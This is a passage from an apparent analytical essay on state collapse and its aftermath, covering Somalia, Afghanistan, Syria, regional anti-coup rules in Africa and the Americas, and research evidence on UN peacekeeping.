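Most measures of living conditions in one study of Somalia improved after its government collapsed, which doesn't fit the usual assumption that any government is better than none. The economist Peter Leeson's *Better Off Stateless* (2007) compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of Barre's rule, 1985–90, with the same measures for 2000–05, and found that 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48.5 years, infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, and the share of people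 in extreme poverty fell from 60% to 43%. Access to clean water stayed at 29%, while adult literacy, school enrolment and income per person fell.

Leeson argues that a sufficiently predatory government can leave people worse off than they would be with no state, though he does not claim that having no state is ideal. He counts Barre's government as one of these. It printed money to pay its bills, seized property and spent heavily on the army while neglecting schools and clinics. In 1988 its air force bombed Hargeisa, one of its own cities.

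That same fact limits how far the finding extends, because the comparison is with an exceptionally bad regime in its final, most violent years. The comparison also covers only the late 1980s and the early 2000s, so it leaves out 1991–92, when the collapse did its greatest harm, and the people who died in the famine.

Somalia received less aid per person in 2000–05 than it had under Barre, which supports Leeson's argument because more aid can't explain the improvement. But foreign agencies ran many of the vaccination programmes and clinics, so some of the apparent progress without a state was the work of organisations that other states paid for. Somalis abroad also sent home large sums, and the national averages include Somaliland, which had a government by then.

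The numbers are unreliable. Barre's officials had reasons to invent statistics, and after 1991 nobody knew the size of the population. In Leeson's table, the share of babies with low birth weight falls from 16% to 0.3%, which can't be right, because the rate in rich countries is far higher.

Some improvement was also likely even without the collapse, because health was improving in much of the world and mobile telephones were spreading everywhere. Benjamin Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh tried to allow for this in *Somalia after State Collapse* (2008) by comparing Somalia with 41 other countries in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2005 Somalia ranked in the top half on five of 13 measures, but near the bottom for infant mortality, immunisation and clean water. This suggests that many Somalis managed to live through the collapse rather than benefited from it. Still, Leeson's narrower point holds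 up fairly well against the objections, so an intervention that restores a government like Barre's may not help its people.

### Afghanistan's two collapses and two Taliban victories

Researchers disagree about when Afghanistan's state collapsed and whether the crisis ended. Lambach and his co-authors date the collapse to 1979, the year of the Soviet invasion. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* (2018) dates the start of the crisis to a left-wing military coup in April 1978 and gives no end date. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Major Episodes of Political Violence*, the beginnings and endings of most such episodes are hard to date exactly.

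Afghanistan's communist government survived for more than three years after the Soviet army left in February 1989, because Moscow kept sending money, fuel and weapons. Those supplies stopped around the end of 1991. President Najibullah could no longer pay the militias he relied on, and the most important of them, under Abdul Rashid Dostum in the north, changed sides. The government fell in April 1992.

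The mujahideen, the rebel parties that had fought the Soviets, signed an agreement to share power that same month, but it failed almost immediately. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, the leader of one party, bombarded Kabul with rockets while other factions fought over its neighbourhoods, and thousands of civilians died. In the provinces, commanders funded themselves with customs duties, road tolls and opium, and received help from Pakistan, Iran and other nearby countries. In the south, a lorry might pass through dozens of checkpoints on one journey.

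The Taliban emerged around Kandahar in 1994, led by religious students and teachers. Traders paid them to clear the roads, much as Mogadishu's merchants later paid the courts, and Pakistan supplied fuel, weapons and advice. Many local commanders joined them or accepted payment to stand aside. The Taliban took Kabul in September 1996 and by 2001 held about nine-tenths of Afghanistan, while their rivals kept a corner of the north-east.

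The United States overthrew the Taliban in late 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, using air power, special forces and Afghan militias opposed to them. That December, Afghan groups agreed on an interim government at a conference in Bonn, where the Taliban were not represented. Several warlords of the 1990s became ministers or governors, so the new state included many of the armed men who had wrecked the old one by fighting each other.

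The Afghan republic held elections, and millions more children went to school. But it always depended on foreign donors, who still covered about three-quarters of public spending near its end, and at the peak more than 130,000 foreign soldiers protected it. The Taliban regrouped, with a refuge in Pakistan and income from taxing trade and opium. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its forces, after talks that excluded the Afghan government.

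The first provincial capital fell to the Taliban on 6 August 2021 and Kabul on the 15th. Many army units surrendered without a fight, through deals that local elders had arranged. Soldiers had gone without pay or food, and the foreign contractors who maintained their aircraft had left. Perhaps most important, each commander had reason to think that the others were about to give up, which can make an army collapse much faster than losing battles would.

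The Taliban have since controlled more of Afghanistan than any other government in over four decades. They allow no elections and bar girls from secondary school. The governments that fell in 1992 and 2021 both had foreign sponsors who paid for an army larger than the country could afford. Najibullah's case suggests that money can keep such an army together for a while after foreign troops leave. Foreign money was still arriving in 2021, but the soldiers no longer believed anyone would come to their aid.

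### Syria since December 2024

On 27 November 2024 an alliance of Syrian rebels attacked government forces near Aleppo. Eleven days later the rebels were in Damascus and President Bashar al-Assad had fled to Russia. The strongest rebel group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), had once belonged to al-Qaeda. It had governed the north-western province of Idlib for years, taxing trade across the Turkish border, so it arrived in Damascus with ministers and police as well as fighters. Assad's conscripts earned very little, and his allies Russia, Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah were distracted or weakened by other wars.

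The takeover was too quick to count as a state collapse under the six-month rule, since most civil servants returned to work under the new government. Replacing the government was much easier than gaining control of all the country's fighters. In January 2025 rebel commanders named the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, interim president and agreed to dissolve their groups into a new army. Two months later, after Assad loyalists attacked security forces on the coast, fighters on the government's side killed large numbers of civilians from the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs. United Nations investigators put the deaths at about 1,400. In July more than a thousand people died in and around Suwayda, a southern province where most people belong to the Druze minority. Israel bombed Damascus during the fighting, and government troops withdrew from most of the province.

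The north-east remained under the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led army that the United States had supported against the Islamic State group. Talks on merging the force into the national army dragged on through 2025. In January 2026 the government attacked. Many of the force's Arab members changed sides, and within days the force lost Raqqa, most of Deir ez-Zor province and the main oilfields. On 30 January its leaders agreed to merge it into the national army in stages.

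By early 2026, little more than a year after Assad's fall, the new government had brought most of Syria under nominal control. Druze militias still held most of Suwayda, and Israeli troops held a strip of the south. Former rebel groups had joined the new army but often kept the same commanders, as China's warlord armies did after 1928. That similarity is a reason not to treat the merger as finished, although Sharaa's rivals are much weaker than Chiang's were.

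### Conquest, settlement, fragmentation and restoration

The outcomes fall into four rough groups. The table covers the longer histories and adds Uganda, Tajikistan and Sierra Leone from the dataset of 15. Some countries appear twice because one outcome later replaced another.

| Outcome | Case | Time from breakdown | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest by one group | China, 1949 | 33 years | One-party rule |
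| | Uganda, 1986 | Under a year | Long rule by the rebel leader |
| | Afghanistan, 1996 | 4 years | Taliban rule until a foreign invasion |
| | Afghanistan, 2021 | Days | Taliban rule |
| | Syria, 2024 | Days | Interim government, partial unification |
| Negotiated settlement | Somaliland, 1991–97 | About 6 years | Competitive elections |
| | Tajikistan, 1997 | 5 years | Power-sharing, then one-man rule |
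| Long fragmentation | China, 1916–28 | 12 years | Nominal unification |
| | Southern Somalia, from 1991 | Over 30 years | A weak federal government and an insurgency |
| Restoration from outside | Afghanistan, 2001 | Months | A state that lasted 20 years |
| | Sierra Leone, 2002 | 4 years | Elections and peaceful changes of government |

Conquest can end a contest for power quickly, and it usually produces the autocrat that Olson expected. Yoweri Museveni, whose rebels took Uganda's capital in January 1986, won another presidential term in January 2026. Most of these conquests fail the test of lawful order, even when the winner firmly controls the country.

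Settlements did better, but they can weaken over time. Tajikistan's peace agreement promised the opposition 30% of government posts. The president gradually removed his former enemies, and in 2015 his government banned their main party. Somaliland's elders were more successful at keeping any one faction from taking all the power, perhaps because no foreign army backed any of the factions, whereas Russia's army backed Tajikistan's president.

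Outside efforts to restore government produced both the clearest success in the table, Sierra Leone, and the most expensive failure, Afghanistan. British, West African and United Nations troops helped Sierra Leone's elected government defeat or disarm the rebels, and voters have since replaced the governing party more than once. The country is small, and its rebels were losing their patron in neighbouring Liberia just as the foreign troops arrived in strength. Afghanistan is far larger, and the Taliban kept their refuge across the border throughout the twenty-year intervention.

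## Rules that deny coup leaders recognition and money

Sierra Leone's elected government survived because thousands of foreign soldiers fought for it. Persuading officers not to seize power would be much cheaper. Other governments can attempt this without sending anyone, by agreeing in advance that a junta will get no recognition, loans or trade.

A coup usually begins with a small group of plotters, and the rest of the army must quickly decide whether to join, resist or wait. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed people involved in Ghana's coups, argues that most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters head for the television station because a confident broadcast can convince everyone else that the coup has already succeeded.

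Outside penalties can raise the chance of success an officer needs before he will join a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that he values his share of a successful coup at 10 and the consequences of joining a failed one, perhaps prison, at -10. He joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. If he is certain that sanctions would halve the value of his share, he needs 10/(5 + 10), or 67%. But if he sees only a 30% chance of sanctions, his share is still worth 8.5 and he needs 54%, so the threat barely deters him. Intervention by a neighbour's air force works differently, by lowering the coup's chance of success.

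Sanctions that could deter many coups could reverse almost none once they have succeeded, because leaders who give up power may face prison or death. They are better off staying even if sanctions halve what power is worth to them.

### Selling a country's oil and borrowing in its name

Coup leaders gain much of the benefit of seizing power only because other countries honour the agreements they sign. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2001), in *Achieving democracy*, argues that two international practices make coups more tempting. Under the "resource privilege", whoever holds power in a country can sell its natural resources, and the buyer becomes the legal owner. Under the "borrowing privilege", they can take out loans that the country must repay.

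Pogge explains the resource privilege by comparing a coup to a warehouse robbery. Robbers who overpower the guards can sell the goods to a fence, but the fence never owns them. If a group overpowers an elected government instead, its customers fully own the oil or copper it sells them, and courts worldwide will protect that ownership. The borrowing privilege does harm for longer. A later democratic government can't refuse to pay a dictator's debts without losing access to international lenders (Open Society Foundations, 2005).

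Niger's junta used both privileges in April 2024, nine months after its coup, when it obtained a $400 million advance from the China National Petroleum Corporation, repayable in crude oil.

Pogge proposes that a democracy amend its constitution, while it still can, to bar any future unconstitutional government from borrowing in the country's name or transferring ownership of public property. Lenders would then know that a restored democracy could lawfully refuse to repay a junta's loans. This would make credit scarce or expensive for the junta without requiring foreign governments to vote for sanctions.

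He suggested that an international panel of jurists decide which governments are unconstitutional. A junta might also retaliate by defaulting on loans the democratic government took out, which would make lenders wary of lending to democratic governments too. An international fund could prevent this by keeping up the payments. The amendment on borrowing looks stronger than the one on resources, because a lender waits years for its money and has to consider whether the next government will repay it, while a refinery can process the oil within weeks.

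In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, Leif Wenar (2008) argues that a country's resources belong to its people, so those who take them by force and sell them are selling stolen goods. Consumers abroad buy some of these goods every day. He proposes that importing countries pass a Clean Trade Act. According to Rethinking Economics' *Clean trade in natural resources*, the act would penalise imports from countries whose citizens lack minimal civil liberties and political rights.

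A second measure, the Clean Hands Trust, deals with countries that keep buying from disqualified regimes. If one of them bought $3 billion of oil, the state applying the measure would tax imports from that country until it had collected $3 billion. It would hold the money for the people whose oil was sold until they had a government that qualified.

According to Cato Unbound's *Can Resource Curse Be Lifted*, John Ghazvinian doubted in a debate that anyone would see this "anti-theft" tariff as different from other tariffs. He seems right, and a large buyer such as China would probably retaliate. Wenar's test also works better against long-standing tyrannies than new juntas, because a junta that leaves the newspapers open for a year might pass it. No major oil importer has adopted the scheme, so its effect on coups is unknown.

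### What the regional rules require

Regional organisations have mostly concentrated on recognition. In 2000 the African Union's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, adopted the Lomé Declaration against unconstitutional changes of government. Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion* (2017) describes how the African Union widened the definition of such changes to cover leaders who manipulate a constitution. In 2001 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a trade bloc that took on security work in the 1990s, agreed its democracy protocol, and the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted a democratic charter.

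| Organisation | What triggers the rules | Who decides | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | A coup, a rebel or mercenary takeover from an elected government, a loser's refusal to leave office, or manipulation of the constitution | Its Peace and Security Council | Suspension, then sanctions; coup leaders may not stand in the next elections |
| ECOWAS | An abrupt end to democracy "by any means" | Heads of state and the Mediation and Security Council | From loss of voting rights to any intervention they think appropriate |
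| OAS | An unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order | Two-thirds of member states | Suspension |

The ECOWAS protocol is the strongest of the three and came into force in 2008, once nine of the 15 members had ratified it (Hartmann 2017, *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia*). The OAS rule is much milder. When Honduran soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in June 2009, the OAS suspended Honduras within a week. The interim government stayed in power until the elections already due that November, and Zelaya never returned to the presidency. The OAS readmitted Honduras in 2011.

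The African Union has strict rules against coups, but its members apply them unevenly. Global Observatory notes that the Union dropped its sanctions on Egypt in 2014 even though the new president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, had been a key figure in the 2013 coup. In Gabon, the general who took power in 2023 won a presidential election in April 2025, and the Union lifted the country's suspension that month. An officer who has watched these cases may reasonably put the chance of lasting penalties closer to 30% than to 100%.

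### Whether the rules reduce coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) introduced the dataset of coup attempts that most researchers now use. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The first version listed 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. The dataset covers only overt attempts, so researchers have to infer deterrence from a fall in the number of attempts.

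Some regional organisations have "democracy clauses", treaty rules that penalise coups. In *Defending Democracy with International Law*, Jacob Wobig compared countries covered by such a clause with countries that were not, and found fewer coup attempts in the covered countries.

Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, studied the African Union and found a decline in coup activity even larger than the one that came with the end of the Cold War. They accounted for the spread of democracy by counting democracies within 1,000 kilometres of each country, across Africa, or worldwide, and the choice of measure made no real difference.

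They also found that the Union deterred coups just as well in countries where it should have had little leverage. They present this as good news for the Union, but it slightly weakens the theory that the fear of losing money stops coups, because that effect should be weaker where the Union can't take much away. Perhaps officers care more about recognition, or perhaps something else was reducing coups everywhere.

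*Coups and Democracy*, by Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, found that most successful coups after 1991 were followed by a competitive election within five years, unlike most earlier ones. These elections came soonest in the countries most dependent on Western aid, which suggests that donors can shorten military rule even when they can't prevent it. However, the coup leader may win the election, as happened in Gabon.

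Countries that accept anti-coup rules already differ from those that don't, which makes it hard to show that the rules have any effect. Suppose 20 countries have obedient armies and a 1% yearly risk of a coup, and another 20 have restless armies and a 5% risk. If 15 of the first group sign a treaty but only five of the second do, the signatories' average risk is 2% and the others' is 4%. The treaty appears to halve the risk even if it has no effect.

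Comparing the same country before and after it signs helps, but governments may sign when they already feel safe. Others may sign because they fear a coup, which would make the rules look less effective than they are. African governments also adopted their rules as the continent's economies were growing faster and the great powers had largely stopped sponsoring coups.

In September 2017, *Silent Guns* (Schiel and Powell 2017) reported that Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt, the longest such stretch since decolonisation according to ACCORD, a South African institute that works on conflict. But since August 2020 soldiers have taken power there at least ten times, with the same rules in force. Either the rules never did as much as the studies up to 2014 suggested, or officers stopped believing that anyone would enforce them. Coup counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation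 is right.

### The Gambia, Niger and Benin

ECOWAS has made three serious attempts in the past decade to stop someone from taking or keeping power unlawfully. The first was against a sitting president, Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994. He lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow and conceded live on television, but withdrew his concession a week later.

Jammeh's term ended on a known date in January, which gave his neighbours time to prepare. On 17 December the ECOWAS heads of state put a standby force on alert. Barrow fled to Senegal and took the oath in the Gambian embassy there on 19 January 2017, and the first troops crossed the border within hours. The force had about 7,000 troops, while the Gambian army had roughly 1,000, about 350 of whom were away on United Nations peacekeeping duty. Jammeh's army chief declared his support for Barrow. On 21 January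 Jammeh left for Equatorial Guinea with most of his belongings, which Hartmann reports were worth $11.4 million. Letting him take them was unjust, but it made surrender much less frightening for him.

The intervention's legal basis was less clear than its result. The United Nations Security Council recognised Barrow but, as Opinio Juris' *Crisis in The Gambia* (2017) explains, did not authorise force. The intervention therefore rested largely on an invitation from Barrow, who had not yet governed.

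In Niger, the coup had succeeded before ECOWAS could meet. The presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023, and the army command endorsed the takeover the next day. ECOWAS closed the borders with Niger, suspended financial transactions and froze the country's assets, which Crisis Group (2023) describes as the strictest sanctions the bloc had ever imposed. It gave the junta one week to restore Bazoum or face measures that might include military intervention. Nigeria also cut off its electricity supply to Niger, which met about 70% of the country's needs, according to Crisis Group.

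The week passed and no troops came. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under juntas, had announced they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. James Barnett, a researcher interviewed in *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (Jamiu, 2025), said Nigeria's army was already too stretched by insurgents and bandits at home. It would have struggled even to reach Niamey, because armed groups held much of the countryside on the way, and the junta presumably knew about both problems.

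In Benin, soldiers led by the head of a special forces unit attempted a coup on 7 December 2025. They captured the army chief and, Gulf News reports, later released him, but they did not win over the army. RANE's *Benin's Foiled Coup Signals Strengthening Franco-Nigerian Coordination in West Africa* (2025) notes that a significant part of the security forces stayed loyal.

During the coup attempt in Benin, President Patrice Talon's government asked Nigeria for help. Obasi recounts in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that the same day, Nigerian jets struck the plotters' positions and troops left for Benin's main city. ECOWAS announced that soldiers from Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone would join them, and France also helped. The government declared the coup over within hours.

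| | The Gambia, 2017 | Niger, 2023 | Benin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (km²) | 11,000 | 1,270,000 | 115,000 |
| Time until outside forces acted | About six weeks | They never did | Hours |
| The country's own army | Small, and its chief changed sides | Backed the junta | Largely loyal |
| Neighbour willing to fight | Senegal | None in practice | Nigeria |
| Result | The election's winner took office | The junta stayed | The coup failed |

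Speed mattered in Benin because, as Barnett told Jamiu, Nigeria had little time before it faced another hostile junta next door. It mattered less in The Gambia, where Jammeh's term had weeks to run. In both countries, though, the soldiers had not united behind the person seizing power, so a neighbour could change the outcome without conquering the country. Three cases can't show how much each factor counted, but the attitude of the local army seems the most important, because Jammeh and the plotters in Benin could see that they were losing their own supporters.

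Guinea-Bissau's coup, less than two weeks before Benin's, supports this view. The country is small, and ECOWAS already had a stabilisation force there. But the army command backed the takeover, and the suspicion that the ousted president had staged it left ECOWAS with no obvious leader to reinstate.

Recognition mattered more than money in the two successes. It gave Barrow and Talon the standing to invite foreign troops, who then secured the outcome. An operation that has to hold a country for years is much harder.

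Benin's constitutional order has survived so far. Talon has since left office, and New Vision's *Benin president reshuffles army top brass a year after foiled coup* (2026) reports that his successor, Romuald Wadagni, replaced the military leadership in November 2026. The constitutional order may not be very democratic, since the main opposition party could not get a candidate onto the presidential ballot.

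### Three members leave the bloc

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. DW's *Niger* (2024) reports that they blamed the sanctions the bloc had imposed after their coups. ECOWAS lifted some of its sanctions on Niger that February, but the three countries left in January 2025. They had already formed the Alliance of Sahel States, in which each promises to defend the others.

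Obasi emphasises another motive, the juntas' resistance to pressure to hold elections. The Nordic Africa Institute's *Ecowas' dilemma* (2024) also blames the bloc's leaders for years of complacency and inconsistency in defending democracy. Some West African presidents have bent their constitutions to stay in office and faced no penalty, which made it easy for the juntas to call ECOWAS a club for incumbents.

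Members can leave any voluntary organisation, and heavier penalties give a junta more reason to do so. ECOWAS now has 12 members, and its protocol no longer binds the three countries where ECOWAS most wanted elections. Those countries are still members of the African Union, though suspended, but the Union has had no more success than ECOWAS in reversing coups.

In Madagascar, Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power on 14 October 2025 after weeks of protests. The African Union suspended the country the next day, but he was sworn in as president two days later. Guinea-Bissau's junta had also ignored a suspension. In *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir*, Ndong (2026) found that repression was growing a year after the coup.

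The rules can end up protecting a junta. After the failed mutiny in Niamey in August 2026, the head of the African Union condemned any attempt to take power by force, according to New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026). The government he was defending had overthrown President Bazoum in a coup three years earlier and was still detaining him.

### The cost to civilians and the pull of other patrons

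The sanctions on Niger hurt its people and did not work. Polity's *Transition in Niger* (2024) reports that retail food prices in Niamey rose by an average of 75% during the six months of sanctions, even though traders smuggled goods around the embargo. The generals controlled the army and the budget, so they were probably the last to face shortages. They did not soften after the pressure eased. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that the junta dissolved the political parties and extended its rule until at least 2030.

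Defenders of sanctions usually argue that a threat everyone believes never has to be carried out. That is a fair reason to announce penalties in advance, but a weak reason to keep food and electricity from a country whose junta is already entrenched. Pogge's amendments would do less direct harm because they leave the borders open and reduce only what a junta can borrow or sell, but civilians would still suffer some of the effects. Foreign donors paid for around 40% of Niger's budget before the coup, so almost any cut in the government's money affects schools and clinics.

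Russia has offered the Sahel's juntas another source of protection. Its Africa Corps had only 200 to 300 personnel in Niger in August 2026, ABC News reports, but they helped save the junta from its own soldiers. It is less clear whether sanctions drove the juntas to seek Russian help. Russian fighters from the Wagner Group reached Mali in December 2021, a month before ECOWAS imposed its harshest measures there, and Russian instructors arrived in Niger in April 2024, after the bloc had begun lifting its sanctions. Both juntas were losing to jihadists and had quarrelled with France, so they had reason to seek a new partner even without sanctions.

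Other patrons make a boycott less effective, whatever drew the juntas to them. Suppose most countries refuse a junta's oil, but one large buyer takes all of it at a 20% discount. If oil were the whole prize, the officer in the earlier example would now value it at 8 instead of 10. He would join a coup that had at least a 56% chance of success. If a boycott had halved the prize, he would have required at least a 67% chance.

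## Restoring order with outside troops and administrators

Nigerian jets helped end Benin's coup in a day because most of Benin's army still obeyed the government. When militias already hold the territory, or the army has dissolved, outsiders have to serve as soldiers and police while they train replacements. This can take more than a decade. United Nations peacekeepers have done most of this work since the end of the Cold War, though regional forces and single powerful states have sometimes led it.

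### From a Security Council vote to a handover

An outside force needs legal permission, usually from the Security Council. A government can also invite foreign troops, but after a collapse nobody may have the standing to do so. The law professor John Yoo (2010), in *Fixing Failed States*, argues that requiring Council permission discourages states from stopping the chaos that follows a collapse. That permission is now hard to get. Campbell and Cunningham (2025), in *UN Peacekeeping is in Decline, What Does this Mean for Global Governance?*, note that the Council last created a new peacekeeping operation in 2014, although armed conflicts have become more common since. They mainly blame divisions among the Council's permanent members.

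If the Council agrees, the UN has to collect soldiers and money from its members. Full deployment often takes around six months (Zeng, *In Search of Lost Peace*, 2025), and some missions never reach full strength. In 2014, the mission in South Sudan had about 7,800 of the 12,500 troops the Council had authorised (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*). Across all UN missions, the number of soldiers and police fell from about 100,000 in 2016 to 52,000 in 2025. People interviewed by United Nations University thought a 25% budget cut could reduce the South Sudan mission's reach by much more than a quarter, because its bases support one another.

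The troops then have to separate the armed groups or defeat them. Separation can work when both sides would like to stop fighting but neither dares to disarm first, which political scientists call a security dilemma. Soldiers stationed between the two sides can protect both while they disarm. Separation doesn't help against a group that expects to win or profits from the war, and few peacekeeping missions are equipped to defeat such a group. Zeng notes that commanders' mandates are often vague and that commanders have considerable discretion, so they may avoid a fight to keep their own troops safe.

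Rebuilding police and courts takes longer than ending the fighting. Infantry can stop a gun battle, but they usually can't investigate a murder or try a suspect. Few countries have spare police officers to send, and a country with no experienced judges can't produce them in a year or two. The new government may also prefer loyal police to police who might arrest a minister.

The last step, the handover, can come too early when the host government wants the mission gone. Mali's junta made the UN mission leave in 2023. Good Authority's *Mali's post-UN experiment has failed* reports that 1,000 to 1,500 Russians replaced a mission that had more than 13,000 soldiers and police at its peak. Joint operations by the Russians and the Malian army have since killed nearly 1,500 civilians. The junta captured the northern city of Kidal two weeks after the peacekeepers left their base there and presented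 this as proof that its strategy worked, but a later 18-hour battle disproved that claim.

### Whether peace lasts longer with peacekeepers

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, studied 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars between 1947 and 1999. In a simple comparison of the cases after the Cold War, peacekeeping seems to make no difference, since fighting resumed in 37% of the cases without UN peacekeepers and 36% of the cases with them.

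That comparison suffers from selection bias, as do comparisons of countries with and without anti-coup treaties. Fortna found that the UN mostly sent peacekeepers to hard cases, which makes peacekeeping look less effective than it is. Peace usually holds when one side has won outright, and the UN rarely goes to such places. Among post-Cold War cases with no clear winner, war returned in eight of 16 without UN peacekeepers and in eight of 23 with them.

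Fortna then used a statistical model to compare the risk of renewed war with and without a mission, adjusting for factors such as how the war ended, how many people it killed and how developed the country was. After the Cold War, peacekeepers of any kind, from the UN or elsewhere, cut the risk by 68%. For example, if a country would otherwise face a 10% chance of renewed war each year, peacekeepers would lower its chance over five years from about 41% to about 15%.

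| Type of mission after 1989 | Reduction in risk while it is present | Reduction if its effect can outlast it |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observers | 81% | 94% |
| Lightly armed traditional force | 86% | 83% |
| Troops with a large civilian staff | 53% | 84% |
| Enforcement, with or without consent | 43% | 73% |
| All missions | 68% | 84% |

The differences between types of mission are uncertain because the post-Cold War model uses only 51 cases. Missions with a large civilian staff, which help with work such as police training and elections, appear much more effective when the estimate includes peace that lasts after they leave, as one would expect if the institutions they help build survive. Enforcement missions, which a country would probably need if armed groups refused to give up power, have the smallest effect in both columns.

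Fortna could adjust only for things she could measure, not for whether the leaders privately wanted peace. Her study begins after the fighting has stopped, so it can't show whether outside troops can drive an armed group from power. It defines peace only as the same parties not going back to war, so a country under a warlord's firm control would also count as peaceful.

### What more troops can do during a war

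Hultman and her co-authors compared the number of UN personnel in ongoing African conflicts each month from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians killed. *Does Peacekeeping Reduce Violence Against Civilians* (Voeten 2013) reports their conclusion that deploying several thousand soldiers and several hundred police "dramatically reduces" these killings. In another study, covering 1992 to 2011, Hultman and colleagues found that a government and a rebel group fighting each other together lost an average of almost 22 people a month in battle when no UN troops were present, and about six when there were 10,000 troops. Adding UN police or observers made no similar difference to battle deaths, probably because they seldom work on the front line.

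Monthly numbers solve part of the selection problem because researchers can see what happens as a mission grows. But Voeten points out that the UN may send more troops after an unusually bad month, when the killing would have subsided anyway. He thinks careful modelling mostly corrects for this.

Matthew Kocher reanalysed the data on civilian deaths and found little sign that peacekeepers had any effect. Violence usually fell before they arrived. Chae describes the dispute in *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. Kocher suggested that fighters may have held back because they knew a mission was coming. Hultman and her colleagues replied that their result held even after they allowed for the date on which the Council approved each mission. Their reply addresses the effect of the announcement, but not the possibility that the Council agrees on a mission more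 easily when a war is already winding down.

Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, dealt with selection more cleverly by using the rotation of African states on the Security Council. States with more power there get more peacekeepers sent to the wars they care about. The rotation has little to do with how each war is going, so it works a little like a lottery that gives some wars extra troops. They still found that peacekeepers protect civilians, although mostly from rebels. A mission needs the host government's permission to move around and is reluctant to confront government soldiers. This is a serious weakness if an armed group has already become the government.

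Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, used past wars to estimate how missions change the chance that a conflict starts, grows, continues or returns. They then combined these effects to simulate the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. With no peacekeeping, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013. Spending $200 billion over the period on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives compared with having no missions. That is about $1.3 million per life, counting only people killed directly.

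The simulation is a weaker guide to how far peacekeeping could expand. *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (2018), the researchers' summary for general readers, lists the six major conflicts of 2013 as Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Syria and Pakistan, and estimates that robust missions could have contained four or five of them. But Congo already had one of the UN's largest missions. Fortna found that countries with large armies almost never accept peacekeepers, and Pakistan seems very unlikely to. The simulation accounts for differences between countries that receive missions and those that don't by modelling each country's earlier conflicts and circumstances, but it has to assume that missions would work about as well in places that have always refused them.

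Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the whole literature in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that researchers should move on from whether peacekeeping works to how and when it does. Studies with different designs agree to an impressive degree. In The Conversation's *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think*, Lise Howard counted 16 conflicts in which the UN had completed complex missions since the Cold War. Encouragingly, 11 of those missions carried out their mandates, and the countries they left had not returned to civil war.

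Most of these studies can't separate the effect of peacekeepers from the effects of great-power agreement, aid and mediation, a problem that Campbell and Cunningham raise. The Council sends a mission only when its permanent members agree, and aid agencies and mediators usually work in the same countries. Researchers may therefore credit the soldiers with some of what these other factors achieved, and missions might do worse if rival powers were backing different sides.

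### After the troops leave

Zeng divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and followed 2,924 of them from 1994 to 2020, including 516 where peacekeepers were based at some point. Squares that received peacekeepers were already more violent, so Zeng compared each square with itself over time and with other squares in the same country and year. After peacekeepers arrived, deadly conflict became less likely and remained so. But deaths rose again in the long run as missions withdrew, and night-time satellite images showed little sign of economic recovery.

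This suggests that outsiders often leave before local police can take over. It doesn't necessarily contradict Fortna, who found that the benefits of a mission can outlast it, because a country can avoid a new civil war while some districts become more dangerous. In the one offensive UN operation that Zeng examined, in Congo in 2013, attacking the armed groups reduced deaths but did little to protect civilians or create lasting peace.

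Where peacekeepers are within a country also matters. The International Peace Institute's *Being Present Where It Counts* (2025) notes that studies have consistently found that a local military presence is a key factor in reducing violence against civilians. In *Local Peace, International Builders* (2025), William Nomikos argues that presence and force are not enough unless residents trust the peacekeepers to be fair. According to UC Santa Barbara, where he works, this trust made people confident that somebody would settle disputes over things like land and cattle without violence. Armed groups often gain support by settling the same disputes, and they can keep doing so if peacekeepers ignore those disputes.

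### Somalia, Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands

An American-led force of about 37,000 landed in Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries. Militia leaders tolerated it, partly because it made no serious attempt to disarm them. In May 1993 the UN took over with fewer, less well-equipped troops and a much bigger task, which included disarming the militias and helping to rebuild the state.

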